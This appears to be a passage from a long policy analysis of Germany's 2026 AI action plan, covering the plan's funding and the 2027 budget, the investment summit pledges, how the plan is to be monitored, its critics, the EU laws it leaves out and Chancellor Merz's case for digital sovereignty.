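The task force collected about 440 existing AI measures from the ministries and found overlaps between them, but it gave no amounts. Stephanie Gast Zepeda, who studies the federal government's digital spending at the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, criticised the omission to Menhard and wants the government to publish the inventory with the amounts. That would be a cheap improvement and might free some money, since two ministries may be paying for much the same thing.

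### The money around the plan

Several large sums appear in the debate about the plan. They come from different sources, and most are not specifically for its measures.

| Kind of money | Amount | Period | Who pays | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funds: High-Tech Agenda | 18 billion euros for six technologies | Before 2029 | Federal government | A political promise; the Bundestag approves the money year by year |
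| Single programme: AI applications in administration and business | 80 million euros | 2027 | Digital ministry | Available under the 2027 budget, but no duty to spend it |
| Single programme: computing infrastructure and AI (IPCEI) | 250 million euros | 2027 | Economy ministry, from a special fund | Figure from the budget draft; no duty to spend it |
| Single programme: SPRIND's competition for frontier labs | 125 million euros | Paid in stages | Federal government | Teams must qualify for each stage |
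| EU funds: AI gigafactories | Up to 10 billion euros for all sites | Winners due by early 2027 | EU and host countries | Germany benefits only if a German bid wins |
| EU funds: research programme Horizon Europe | More than 8 billion euros for AI | Since 2021 | EU | Grants for which researchers across Europe compete |
| Private pledges | About 230 billion euros, not only for AI | Differs by company | German and foreign companies | Mostly plans that companies can change |

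The High-Tech Agenda is the plan's largest federal source of funding. Merz promised 18 billion euros for AI, quantum computing, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral mobility, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), which gives no separate figure for AI.

The money is also hard to trace through the ministries. The AI roadmap in Hightech Agenda Deutschland names five federal ministries and the states as responsible for a single goal, increasing the number of German AI products. The agenda is more than a year older than the plan, so its 18 billion euros are not new money for the plan's 18 measures.

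A German gigafactory would bring in EU money, but host countries have to at least match the EU's contribution, so about half of the public funding would probably come from German budgets. The government would also have to pay for the computing time it has promised to buy.

### AI in the 2027 budget

The Bundestag adopted the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026, less than four weeks after the plan came out. dpa-AFX's *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt für 2027* (2026) puts spending at 556 billion euros. The agency's *OFFIZIELLE KORREKTUR/ROUNDUP 2* (2026) reports an official correction giving 316 votes in favour. Including special funds held outside the core budget, the federal government can spend about 664 billion euros in 2027, according to the Bundestag's *„Das Parlament“: Bundeshaushalt 2027 beschlossen* (2026).

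The plan had little chance to influence these figures. The cabinet was due to adopt the draft budget on 6 July (Bitkom, 2026), only four days after the task force first met. In November, the budget committee raised the digital ministry's core budget to 1.52 billion euros, 72 million more than in the draft (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). Even if all of the increase went to AI, it would pay for only a few of the smaller measures.

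The digital ministry also gets 3.75 billion euros from the debt-financed special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which brings its total to about 5.3 billion. Roughly 2.6 billion is for broadband and 1 billion for digitising public administration. The ministry says 80 million is available for specific AI applications in administration and business, which is 1.5 per cent of its total.

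The 80 million euros is strangely small compared with the growth the government expects. According to DW, the economy ministry projects that widespread AI use in industry could add at least one percentage point to annual growth, starting in 2026. One per cent of German GDP is about 45 billion euros. The projection looks optimistic, but even a tenth of that gain would be more than fifty times the 80 million.

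Other parts of the budget also fund AI, so the government's total is more than 80 million. Menhard found that only three of the more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's core budget have AI in their titles. Most of the AI money is in lines that also pay for other things. The ministry did not answer her question about how its AI spending breaks down.

Agora tried to work out total federal AI spending for 2026. Budget lines with a clear connection to AI add up to just over 800 million euros in the core budget, with 72 per cent of this in the research ministry and 14 per cent in the digital ministry. But many of these lines also cover other technologies. The individual items within them that concern AI come to just under 400 million euros, of which 274 million is for items that mix AI with something else and about 125 million is clearly for AI.

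The 2026 core budget therefore contains between 125 and 800 million euros for AI, depending on how strictly AI spending is defined. The figure is probably nearer the middle, since at least some of the funding shared between AI and other purposes must go to AI. The range excludes AI projects in the special fund. With a range this wide, the Bundestag could hardly tell whether the plan had increased AI spending.

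Judging by a few lines in the draft budget, federal AI funding may well grow in 2027, though mainly for infrastructure. The digital ministry's largest AI line, for sovereign data infrastructure and AI, falls by about 9 per cent. But a line for distributed computing and AI in the special fund rises from 10 to 250 million euros, an increase far larger than the cut. The economy ministry manages this second line, which is important for Germany's share in the European IPCEI projects.

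The ministries may not spend all of this money, because a budget line permits spending but doesn't require it. *Der Digitalhaushalt 2026*, an analysis by Bertschek, Breithaupt and colleagues (2026) for Agora and the economic research institute ZEW, found that little of the digital money in the special fund was being spent. Large European projects are especially prone to delay because companies often have to wait for approval from Brussels.

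The same study puts all federal digital spending at 24.2 billion euros in 2026, up from 20.4 billion in 2025. The armed forces account for about 3 billion of the increase. Excluding the armed forces, digital spending in the core budget stagnates, and its share of the budget falls.

The medium-term financial plan gives the AI measures no firmer basis. The finance ministry updates this five-year forecast every year, and the version accompanying the 2027 budget runs to 2030, the AI plan's target year. The Bundestag doesn't vote on the forecast, so its figures for later years are not binding. It also groups spending by broad area of government. Bertschek and colleagues point out that the federal budget has no uniform classification even for digital spending as a whole, let alone for AI.

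In the summer of 2025, the federal government's financial plan showed a gap of about 170 billion euros for 2027 to 2029. New AI projects will have to compete for money with defence, pensions and rising interest payments.

The 2028 budget is the first that the government can draft with the plan in mind. On the usual timetable, the cabinet will adopt it in summer 2027, the Bundestag will pass it that November, and ministries can start spending in January 2028. By then, most or all of the 12 to 18 months that the ministries call decisive will be over. To fund the plan sooner, they would have to move money from existing programmes or ask for a supplementary budget in 2027.

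### The investment summit's 230 billion euros

Private companies are supposed to pay for most of the expansion. About 200 executives came to Berlin on 19 and 20 October 2026 for the government's "Invest in Germany" summit. On the second morning, Economy Minister Katherina Reiche said investment pledges totaled more than 225 billion euros, according to *Investitionsgipfel*, a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Merz then gave a figure of around 230 billion, almost certainly for the same pledges.

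The total includes projects that companies had already announced, according to *Companies agree to invest 230 billion euros in Germany* (2026), a report on the government-backed site deutschland.de. The report doesn't give their share of the total. Merz mentioned the Schwarz Group as one of the investors. If he meant its data centre in Lübbenau, about 11 billion euros of the total was announced in 2025.

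Companies gave very different amounts of detail:

| Investor | Pledge | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 16 billion euros | 2027 | Data centres, AI, satellite internet, logistics and other projects |
| Brookfield, an asset manager | Several tens of billions | Five years | Energy, digital infrastructure and industry |
| Nvidia | Stakes in four start-ups, amounts undisclosed | Not given | Robotics, aerospace and other fields |

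Merz also named projects by Microsoft, the energy company RWE and the drug maker Sanofi, so much of the money is not for AI. VerkehrsRundschau's *Investitionsgipfel soll Milliarden nach Deutschland bringen* lists energy, transport infrastructure and semiconductors as other subjects of the summit. Nobody has published a figure for AI. Even Amazon's pledge can't be counted as AI spending, because a parcel warehouse counts as logistics.

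Bitkom estimates that companies are investing 23.5 billion euros in German data centres in 2026. At that rate, they would spend just under 120 billion euros over five years, about half of the 230 billion pledged. So even if half of the pledged money were for data centres over five years, investment would only continue at its present rate.

The economist Maurice Höfgen calls the total political marketing. In *Merz wedelt mit Milliarden?* (2026), he describes it as a mixture of plans, announcements and declarations of intent that differ in how firm they are and when the money would be spent. He is right about the total, since adding one year of Amazon's spending to five years of Brookfield's produces a number with no clear meaning. But some of the projects in it are real. Schwarz, for example, is already building in Lübbenau.

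On the same day, ntv's *Merz* (2026) reported in its headline that companies wanted to invest a still larger sum, 800 billion euros, in Germany. This is probably the latest total for "Made for Germany", an initiative whose members promised 631 billion euros by 2028 when they launched it in July 2025. The two sums may overlap, so it would be wrong to add them.

The main advantage of private money over the federal budget is speed. DW reports that Deutsche Telekom planned, built and opened an AI data centre in Munich with nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips in six months. It did so partly by converting an existing building. In February 2026, soon after the opening, the company said customers were using more than a third of the capacity. That is a decent start, but it suggests that companies won't keep building at this pace unless demand grows too.

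### Compared with American companies

ATHENE, the cybersecurity research centre, estimated in 2025 or earlier that the United States was investing several hundred billion euros a year in AI, mostly from business. Spending has grown since. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about 220 billion dollars for the year, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion. The four companies' plans total up to 740 billion dollars, or roughly 630 billion euros.

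The four companies' capital spending therefore exceeds Germany's core budget for 2027. They spend as much as the High-Tech Agenda's 18 billion euros in about ten days, and as much as the digital ministry's 80 million euros in just over an hour.

But the comparison exaggerates the gap. The companies' figures are worldwide and include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. The companies also expect to earn back their investments from customers around the world, whereas the German government mostly pays for research, grants and its own software. A state doesn't have to match private investors if it can persuade them to build. ATHENE itself thinks Germany could become one of the leading AI nations by 2030 with the right strategy, although this would take a lot of money.

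The 23.5 billion euros going into German data centres is a fairer figure to compare with the four American companies' capital spending, which is about 27 times as large. The American economy is five to six times the size of Germany's, so economic size explains only part of the difference. The comparison is still rough, because it compares four companies' global spending with everyone's data-centre spending in Germany.

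Figures for companies' worldwide capital spending and for investment in Germany overlap, because both include Amazon's data centres in Germany. Amazon plans to invest 16 billion euros there in 2027 alone, nearly as much as the federal government has promised for all six technologies of the High-Tech Agenda before 2029.

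## How the plan is to be carried out, and what critics say

Because the plan comes with no new money, much depends on whether the ministries hold one another to it. The task force that wrote it will stay in place for this purpose. According to Hesse, state secretaries will meet at least once a quarter to monitor progress and adjust the measures where necessary.

Quarterly meetings are probably frequent enough for a programme that runs to 2030, but they look less adequate for the 12 to 18 months that the ministries call decisive, when the state secretaries might meet only four to six times.

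The task force also has little power over its members. Under the German constitution, each minister runs their own ministry within the chancellor's general guidelines, and the cabinet settles disputes between ministers. Markus Richter, who leads the task force, can ask the economy ministry why a project is late but can't order it to speed the project up.

Hesse mentions no penalty for missing a target and no minister who would have to answer for it. The digital ministry is the obvious candidate because it coordinates the work, but other ministries control most of the policies involved, including research programmes and immigration rules. The Bundestag can question ministers but can't dismiss them individually. It can only replace the chancellor, which ends the whole government, and it won't do that over a missed target for AI start-ups.

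### What the state secretaries can measure

Some of the most important figures for quarterly monitoring are not updated every quarter. The Federal Statistical Office surveys companies' use of AI once a year, so most meetings will have no new figure to discuss. The government intends to check its data-centre figures only at the end of the legislative term. Until then, the task force could use Bitkom's estimates.

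The target for federal agencies is much easier to meet than dpa's summary suggested. Menhard (2026), in *KI-Torschlusspanik*, quotes the plan's wording, under which more than 90 per cent of agencies should make productive use of at least one AI application, either for core tasks or to relieve their central department. That department usually handles staff, budgets and IT, so a program that sorts invoices is enough.

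At the summit, Thomas Jarzombek, another state secretary in the digital ministry, described a far more ambitious goal, saying the federal administration should charge its processes "90 per cent" with AI by 2030. An agency with a thousand procedures could meet the plan's target by using AI in one of them, but would need to use it in 900 to meet Jarzombek's goal. The task force should decide how to count before it publishes any results.

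The government may not publish any progress reports, since Hesse mentions monitoring but no public reports. Opposition parties can get some of the information by submitting written questions, which the government has to answer. The Left party obtained its count of AI applications in the ministries this way. But the answers cover only the questions asked. A public list of the indicators, updated once a year, would cost little.

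No formal step to carry out the plan seems to have become public in the month after the summit. The first quarterly meeting is due by early February 2027, so this isn't a delay yet. In an interview on 1 December, Wildberger said he expects AI to produce strong growth but conceded that it may make it harder for young people to start a career, which he called a "generational task", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026).

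### A deadline for the next government

The next regular federal election is due in early 2029. If the state secretaries hold only the minimum number of meetings, they will have met about nine times by then and will have about seven meetings left before the end of 2030.

The next government doesn't have to hold those seven meetings, because the plan is an agreement between ministries, not a law. Bills that the Bundestag hasn't passed by the end of its term lapse. A new chancellor can also reorganise the ministries by decree, as Merz did to create the digital ministry in 2025. The task force and the ministry that leads it could both be gone before 2030.

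Targets for 2028 would largely solve this, because the present government would have to report on them before the election and answer for any shortfall. They are easy to derive. If AI use grows in a straight line from its 2024 level, about 70 per cent of large companies and 43 per cent of smaller ones should be using it in 2028. Steady growth in AI computing capacity would bring Germany to about 1,150 megawatts by then.

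### What became of the 2018 strategy

Germany has tried a long AI programme before. Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted a national AI strategy on 15 November 2018 and updated it in December 2020. Funding was planned until 2025, by which time two more chancellors had taken office.

The strategy was meant to make Germany and Europe leading places for developing and using AI. Its update (Bundesregierung, 2020) lists aims such as training and attracting more specialists, providing internationally competitive computing infrastructure, and spreading AI among smaller companies, but the list contains no numbers. The 2026 plan is clearly better in this respect, because it sets numerical targets that anyone can check.

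In 2023 and 2024 the three ministries in charge reviewed the strategy and commissioned the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies, to help. Its *OECD-Bericht zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2024) allows a rough comparison of promises and results:

| Promise in 2018 or 2020 | OECD's findings in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 5 billion euros by 2025, raised from 3 billion | 3.5 billion euros allocated |
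| Wide use of AI, especially in smaller companies | Slow uptake compared with Europe's leaders, and manufacturing behind other sectors |
| More AI specialists | Demand far above supply, but nobody knows the exact gap |
| Strong research and modern computing infrastructure | Research among the best in the world, and more computing power than most of Europe |
| Involvement of civil society | Mostly employers and unions consulted |

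The allocation was 1.5 billion euros below the promised 5 billion. The OECD's figure is provisional, since the programme still had a year to run and allocated money is not always spent. The OECD calculated that the allocation came to about 6 euros per inhabitant per year, compared with 6.50 in Britain and up to 7.50 in the United States. The American figure covers only research and development, so the real gap between Germany and the United States was probably larger. The full 5 billion would have come to about 8.50 euros, more than either country's figure.

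The share of companies using AI rose from about 6 per cent in 2019, according to a survey cited in the 2020 update, to about 20 per cent in 2024, according to the Federal Statistical Office. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable. More than half of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, as chatbots spread. The strategy's advice centres may have helped, but better and cheaper products very likely did more. If the 2026 targets are met, the government will again find it hard to show that its measures were the reason.

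In 2024 the OECD counted Germany's supercomputers as a major competitive advantage, but two years later the ministries described computing as a weakness. Both judgements can be right, because the OECD was mainly discussing machines for researchers, and the amount of computing that companies need for AI has grown enormously since. A capacity target set in 2026 could become outdated just as quickly, so the task force's power to adjust the plan may matter more than the original numbers.

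The OECD found that under the earlier strategy, ministries ran their AI projects under their own rules, probably duplicated some work and got too little leadership from the Chancellery. The current government has learned something from this, and its task force has made a joint inventory with a mandate from the chancellor's National Security Council. The OECD also warned that the federal states were moving at different speeds and often lacked expertise, but they had no seat on the task force.

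### Wildberger's case for speed

Wildberger presented the plan to the summit as an economic opportunity. Menhard reports that he said in his opening speech, "AI can be our comeback if we embrace it fully". She contrasts this with the car industry, where Volkswagen had announced in March that its profit had fallen by 44 per cent. Wildberger called for fewer doubters and warned against overrating the risks, saying Germany must not fall behind the leaders in AI.

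On the second day he put this more sharply, contrasting "Team Yes" with "Team No". His "Team No" included people who point to risks or ask whether AI does what its makers promise, according to Menhard (2026) in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, an article for the media service of the Catholic news agency KNA.

The division can rouse an audience, but it is a poor basis for decisions because a person can want AI to check building applications for missing documents and still object to software that casts doubt on an asylum seeker's origins. The state secretaries also need people who will tell them when a measure isn't working, and the division now treats those people as opponents.

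Wildberger wants both speed and trust, and he wants to take people along, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026). The Bundesregierung published a speech reviewing its digital policy, in which the speaker set the government a demanding standard by saying that trust comes from delivery and not from announcements.

The German government had begun 59 per cent of its digital projects but completed only 14 per cent by early October 2026, according to Bitkom's *Digitalpolitik* (2026). It had been in office for 17 months by then, a little over a third of the way to the next election. New laws and IT systems take years, so a low completion rate is partly normal at this stage. Still, going by Bitkom's figures, the government seems better at starting projects than finishing them, and the plan adds more projects.

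Menzel headlined her article on the plan "Not a report, a work order", while the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie chose "More report than real strategy". Compared with an actual work order, the Zentrum's headline is closer to the truth for now. A work order normally sets out who has to do what, by when and at what price, and the customer can refuse to pay for bad work. The plan has deadlines but no prices, and the ministries are both the customer and the contractor.

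### How much of the plan is old

Four examples show that the Zentrum is mostly right to call the measures familiar:

| Subject | Before the plan | In the plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | At least four times the 2025 level by 2030 (March 2026) | Four times the 2025 level by 2030 | None of substance |
| AI start-ups | Four times the 2025 number by 2030 (May 2026) | Three times as many by 2030 | Probably less ambitious |
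| Frontier labs | At least three in Europe (May 2026) | German involvement in at least three | Looser wording |
| AI security institute | Council decision in June 2026, work begun in August | Expansion, supported by all ministries | A new commitment without a budget |

Two of the four targets became weaker within six months, just as the ministries were warning that time was running out. An inventory was bound to repeat things, but that doesn't explain the weaker targets. The target of 80 per cent for large companies is new, with no counterpart in the May roadmap.

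The repetition is a more serious problem because the ministries themselves warn of a growing gap even though most of these measures are already under way. Either the measures are too weak or they haven't had time to work. Lack of time is a plausible explanation for the data-centre strategy, which was less than eight months old in November, but less so for data spaces or advice to small companies, which governments have been funding for years. The Zentrum concludes that the measures hardly do justice to the problem and disappoint both business and civil society.

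Other critics include experts interviewed for the taz newspaper article *In diesen KI-Bereichen könnte Deutschland punkten* (Bergt, 2026), who advised Germany against taking part in the AI race at all and pointed to particular fields where it could do well. The plan's industrial models fit that advice better than its general goal of narrowing the gap.

### The missing EU laws

The Zentrum would have expected the task force to explain what Germany wants from three EU laws that the plan barely mentions or omits: the planned Cloud and AI Development Act; the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk; and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms can use their power over customers and competitors.

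Wildberger used the summit to call for deregulation that would include the AI Act. His ministry had prepared a separate law to put the Act into effect in Germany. That law spreads supervision across existing authorities, with the Federal Network Agency as coordinator. In February, Table.Media's *AI oversight in Germany* (2026) reported warnings from academics and companies that this arrangement could cause friction and uneven enforcement.

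In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, his speech presenting the law to the Bundestag in March, Wildberger (2026) described a founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the United States was faster and simpler. The anecdote is weak evidence, since a start-up may find its first customer there simply because there are more customers, but it shows that he wants the rules to be faster and simpler.

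The separate law may explain why the plan contains little about the AI Act, but not why it omits the other two laws. The ministries can't have left them out merely because the EU is responsible for them, since the plan covers EU gigafactories and EU cybersecurity rules. Perhaps the ministries disagreed about them. This is a guess, but a paper that every ministry has to approve is likely to omit disputed subjects.

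The government had advice from a group of experts, the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, which wrote a final report on competition and AI. A list of recommendations hosted by T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, very probably comes from the same group. Its recommendations to the government are to support strict enforcement of the DMA and competition law, and to simplify the AI Act and data protection rules where they cause disproportionate work. This distinction is sensible, but it also suits the commission members who are managers at Telekom, SAP and Siemens, because the DMA mostly burdens their American rivals, while the AI Act applies to their own companies too.

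The DMA could matter a great deal for the plan's European models. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of software companies, told Menhard that AI models are now deeply integrated into established applications, platforms and operating systems. An office that gets an American assistant with its word processor has little reason to look for a European one, even if a good one exists. Public funding for a fallback model doesn't change that, but enforcing competition rules against such bundling might, at almost no cost to the federal budget.

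### Who was asked, and what they would have raised

The 2020 update drew on seven expert forums with participants from business, science, politics and society. The OECD still criticised German AI policy for relying mainly on employers and unions and usually leaving out civil society, minorities and environmental groups. In 2026 only ministries sat on the task force, so employers and unions were left out as well.

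In return, the government moved faster and had a finished text after four months. It could have asked for outside opinions at the summit, but Menhard reports that the organisers moved critics to side events or didn't invite them. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie welcomes Merz's statement at the summit that AI is social policy, but asks where his government acts on it (*KI als Gesellschaftspolitik*, 2026). Leisegang considers the summit a missed chance to discuss how society should regulate AI.

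The plan's chapter on society aims, by Menhard's account, to strengthen trust in AI and promote participation, democracy and social cohesion. The indicator she quotes for this field is the target for 80 per cent of people to use AI, which measures use more than trust. Many people distrust a piece of software but use it because their employer has installed it.

Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, would have asked more practical questions about how easily people can reach a public office online, whether the office protects their privacy and whether they find reliable information. Horstmann would have liked a debate about what Germany wants to use AI for and what it doesn't. She thinks the government's insistence on more AI only creates justified scepticism and fear.

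The digital ministry is developing a tool called Spark-KI Workflow to speed up permits, and AI agents in the federal administration already check whether applications are complete. Menhard objects that AI speeds up a procedure along with all its mistakes. For example, an agency that requires three unnecessary certificates will notice sooner that one is missing, but applicants would be better off if the agency stopped requiring them.

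Jobs are the largest social question, and the minister has been undecided on it. In an interview published on 13 October, Wildberger said the state had to tax the very high revenue from AI and could spend the money on retraining people for work such as skilled trades or nursing. The same day he said he wanted growth and was "not talking about new taxes", though he didn't rule them out for later. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, notes that he gave no rate, tax base or timetable, and argues that such a tax would target the tool instead of the problem.

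Seven weeks later, Wildberger called the difficulty young workers have in starting their careers a task for a generation. But the skills measures in Hesse's summary are for AI specialists, who will have the least trouble finding a job. If the task force uses its right to adjust the plan, the skills measures would be a good place to start.

The opposition had set out its own priorities before the plan appeared. The Greens' motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, by Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, shares the government's aims of a stronger economy and digital sovereignty but puts Europe at the centre. The Bundestag motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* very probably comes from the Left party, whose inquiries it cites. It warns that AI is no cure-all and asks the government to take the social risks seriously. After 2029, a government that included the Greens could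 keep much of the plan, while one that depended on the Left would probably change the target for federal agencies first.

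## How the plan fits Merz's call for digital sovereignty

Merz spoke about digital sovereignty at the digital summit in Berlin on 2 November 2026, the day the plan came out. Stanciuc, citing Reuters, calls the event an "AI conference", but Euronews' *Merz beim Digitalgipfel* (2026) reports that he spoke at the summit that day, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie quotes the same argument from his keynote there. Stanciuc's description is roughly right, since the summit was mainly about AI, according to the preview *Friedrich Merz News*.

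### The argument of the speech

Merz described AI as "automated problem-solving competence" and, Leisegang reports, expects it to solve problems more and more automatically in every field of research and every part of society. On this view, a country that rents its AI from abroad also depends on others for its science, industry and public services.

Merz argued that countries that do not control the technology will rely increasingly on those that do. He therefore called digital sovereignty an existential question and asked who will be able to shape the technological foundations of their own freedom. He said Germany must "at all costs" avoid depending entirely on others and should aim to develop and run its own technology, from hardware to software. He admitted that this would take "an enormous technological and organisational effort". After a five-day trip to Singapore, Japan and South Korea,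 he said Germany wanted to work on it with like-minded governments, and named Canada and France.

Merz's argument is weakest where it moves from reliance to existential danger. Germany also imports most of its oil and nearly all of its phones. Dependence becomes dangerous when there are few suppliers, replacing them takes a long time and a foreign government is willing to exploit the dependence. The most capable AI models meet all three conditions, as Washington's order to Anthropic showed in June. Merz's conclusion is sound for those models, but much less convincing for translation software or customer-service chatbots, which many companies offer.

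His aim is also less clear than it sounds in English. In the Zentrum's German quotation, Germany must be able to *control* technologies along the whole value chain independently, securely and by itself. An operator can control technology that someone else built, so if both reports refer to the same sentence, the German version allows for imported chips and models, which the English one seems to rule out.

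### Three meanings of digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty can mean making everything oneself, being able to switch suppliers, or having bargaining power because others need something in return. Merz drew on all three meanings, while the ministries rely mostly on the ability to switch suppliers.

| Meaning | What Germany would need | In Merz's speech | In the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making everything oneself | Its own chips, chip factories, cloud services and frontier models | Own technology from hardware to software | Research on new designs for chips and models |
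| Being able to switch | A usable alternative to each important product, outside the first supplier's jurisdiction | The warning against depending entirely on others | European fallback models and more varied chip supply chains |
| Bargaining power | A product that others can't easily replace, and the will to withhold it | The claim that only front-runners can be sovereign | Industrial models built on German data |

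No country makes the leading AI chips entirely by itself. American companies design them, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using Dutch machines with German mirrors. TSMC's factory in Dresden is meant to make chips several generations older, for cars and industrial equipment. A factory for the most advanced chips costs around 20 billion euros or more, so a single one would use up the 18 billion euros that the High-Tech Agenda provides for six technologies.

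Starting with models is cheaper, and ATHENE links Germany's dependence to its lack of homegrown frontier models. Keeping up with the leading developers costs far more than a single training run, because they constantly train new models and need huge data centres to run them. Still, a European frontier model is a conceivable goal for 2030, unlike a complete European supply chain.

Being able to switch suppliers is easier than producing everything domestically, as Germany found with natural gas. Before 2022, it bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia. When those deliveries stopped, it bought more from Norway and other countries rather than producing all its own gas, and it opened its first terminal for liquefied gas within about ten months. The change was very expensive, but it worked because other suppliers existed.

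Some AI suppliers are much harder to replace than others. An office whose software works with several models can switch models within days. Moving a large organisation's data and programs to a different cloud provider can take months or years. Germany has few other options for the most powerful AI chips, since the main alternatives to Nvidia are also American or come from China. A ministry could test its dependence by turning off its main AI supplier's services for a day and seeing which work continues.

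Bargaining power can protect a country that cannot switch suppliers. In October 2025 China tightened its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and China suspended the new controls. China could get this result without making everything itself, but it needed to supply one thing that American industry could not quickly replace, and Washington had to believe that China would withhold it.

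Germany's best equivalent is its share in the Dutch chip machines, but it would have to act together with the Netherlands. The industrial models are a less promising source of power. An American factory might pay well for a German model that predicts when a machine will fail, but it could manage without one, and the US government would hardly change a security decision to keep it. The German government's AI roadmap of May, published by Hightech Agenda Deutschland, aims to position the country as a supplier of AI products and applications. Selling these would bring in revenue, but they would give Germany influence only if they were very hard to replace.

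Merz's claim that "only if we are front-runners can we be sovereign," as reported by the Zentrum, is the hardest to reconcile with the plan. The ministries want to narrow the gap to the United States and China, so if he meant AI as a whole, Germany would not be sovereign even if the plan succeeded. He more likely meant leadership in particular fields, such as AI for industry. Even then the claim is too strong, because a buyer with three good suppliers has real freedom without leading in any field.

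The ability to switch is the best aim for 2030. Germany could achieve it for most uses of AI within a few years, and officials can test whether the country has it. EFI (2026) recommends keeping central elements of value creation in Europe, which fits a mix of switching and bargaining power better than it fits an attempt to make everything at home.

### Where speech and plan agree and conflict

Merz and the ministries agree that Germany should use foreign models for now. He said German companies would have to rely on them until the country's own were ready, because the companies would otherwise become less competitive. The first of the plan's four tracks for models is access to the best foreign ones.

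Merz's call and the plan differ on what should happen later. Merz's "until" implies that German models will eventually replace American ones, and Leisegang also describes the government's aim as models that compete with the American ones. In the plan, as the Zentrum interprets it, European general-purpose models serve as a fallback. A replacement, unlike a fallback, has to be about as good as the best American model of its day, and German companies have to prefer it when they can choose freely.

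Neither the reports on the speech nor those on the plan mention a date or a test for deciding when European models are ready. Without one, the government can keep calling its use of American models temporary indefinitely. The Zentrum observes that German governments have followed this double strategy for decades while dependence on American companies has steadily grown.

In his speech, Merz included hardware in his ambition for digital sovereignty, but the plan conflicts with this. The quadrupling of AI computing capacity will depend mostly on American chips, and the plan's measures on chips will not change that by 2030.

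The partners Merz named would not solve the hardware problem either. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere could help with models, but they also depend on American chips. South Korea and Japan, which he had just visited, have more to offer on hardware. Two Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and machines for chip factories. Working with them would spread Germany's dependence over more countries, though the technology would still be foreign. This would protect Germany only partly, because American export rules can also cover products that foreign companies make with American technology.

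The plan fully matches Merz's position that Germany needs more computing capacity. He announced an expansion at the summit and stressed security and trust, according to the agency report *Merz kündigt Ausbau der KI-Infrastruktur an* (2026). The conflict is over who controls that capacity, because the plan's target, unlike Merz's ambition, does not distinguish between German and American owners.

After the October investment summit, Beckedahl (2026) wrote in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf* that the government had given up on digital sovereignty. In his account, Nvidia received a "gift" of 300 million euros for graphics cards so that Merz could appear on stage with the company's chief executive. He also wrote that Nvidia would draw the German start-ups it funds into its own product range.

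The word "gift" is unfair, because Germany would get very roughly 7,500 chips for the money. Beckedahl has a stronger point about the start-ups, because a young company that builds its product around Nvidia's software will find it hard to change to another chip. The investments could therefore reduce Germany's ability to switch.

Beckedahl also dismisses Amazon's pledge for 2027, which he says is close to what the company has spent in Germany each year recently. If so, the pledge adds little new capacity, but it doesn't make the country much more dependent either. He would prefer the government to enforce its laws against digital market power, which would more directly support the ability to switch providers.

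Merz puts less emphasis on urgency than the ministries do with their deadline of 12 to 18 months. He called for more speed in Germany and Europe, as dpa-AFX reports in *POLITIK/ROUNDUP* (2026). But he saw no reason for haste at any price and said that politics should keep to the pace of human life, according to the regional newspaper Tageblatt. The two positions are compatible, since a government can build data centres quickly and still take its time before it lets AI influence asylum decisions.

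Money is a more serious conflict. Merz called the question existential, but his ministries agreed on a plan that is expressly not a basis for funding decisions. By contrast, in March 2025, before he became chancellor, his party and the Social Democrats won the votes to change the constitution so that defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the debt limit. The same package made possible the special fund that now pays for some AI infrastructure, but Merz has not made a comparable effort for AI itself.

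A full defence-style programme would probably be a mistake, because nobody knows which European laboratory or chip design deserves that much money. A smaller commitment, such as guaranteeing several years of federal spending on European AI models, would be enough to show that Merz is serious about digital sovereignty.

Leisegang also sees a conflict in data protection. The German government wants the EU to loosen the General Data Protection Regulation so that developers can train AI models on personal data. He expects this to benefit companies, above all the market leaders from the United States and China, at the expense of people's rights. European developers would also gain access to more data, but the large American platforms hold far more personal data than Mistral or SAP. The change would therefore probably strengthen the companies on which Merz wants Germany to depend less.

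### From the 2025 summit to the speech

Merz's message goes back to the Franco-German summit on European digital sovereignty, held in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Wildberger summed up the summit's purpose in the BMDS press release *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025): "We must reduce dependencies." Investment in key technologies and stronger European solutions were meant to make Europe less dependent on third parties, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*.

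Table.Media's *Digital summit* (2025) reported that Austria used the occasion to introduce a declaration for all EU states that aimed to promote domestic solutions. The German and French electrical industry associations asked for more investment in European technology. Their members would receive some of that investment, but the request at least addressed hardware, the part of the supply chain where Europe is weakest.

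Jan Oetjen, the head of the Berlin hardware maker Fritz, urged the German and French governments to carry out their measures uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone. heise's *European Digital Summit* concluded that they could not be that uncompromising together because of noticeable differences between Berlin and Paris. French governments have long wanted public authorities to favour European suppliers, while German ones have usually worried more about keeping markets open. The ministers did agree that Europe's future depended on who leads and who follows, an idea Merz repeated a year later in his remark about front-runners.

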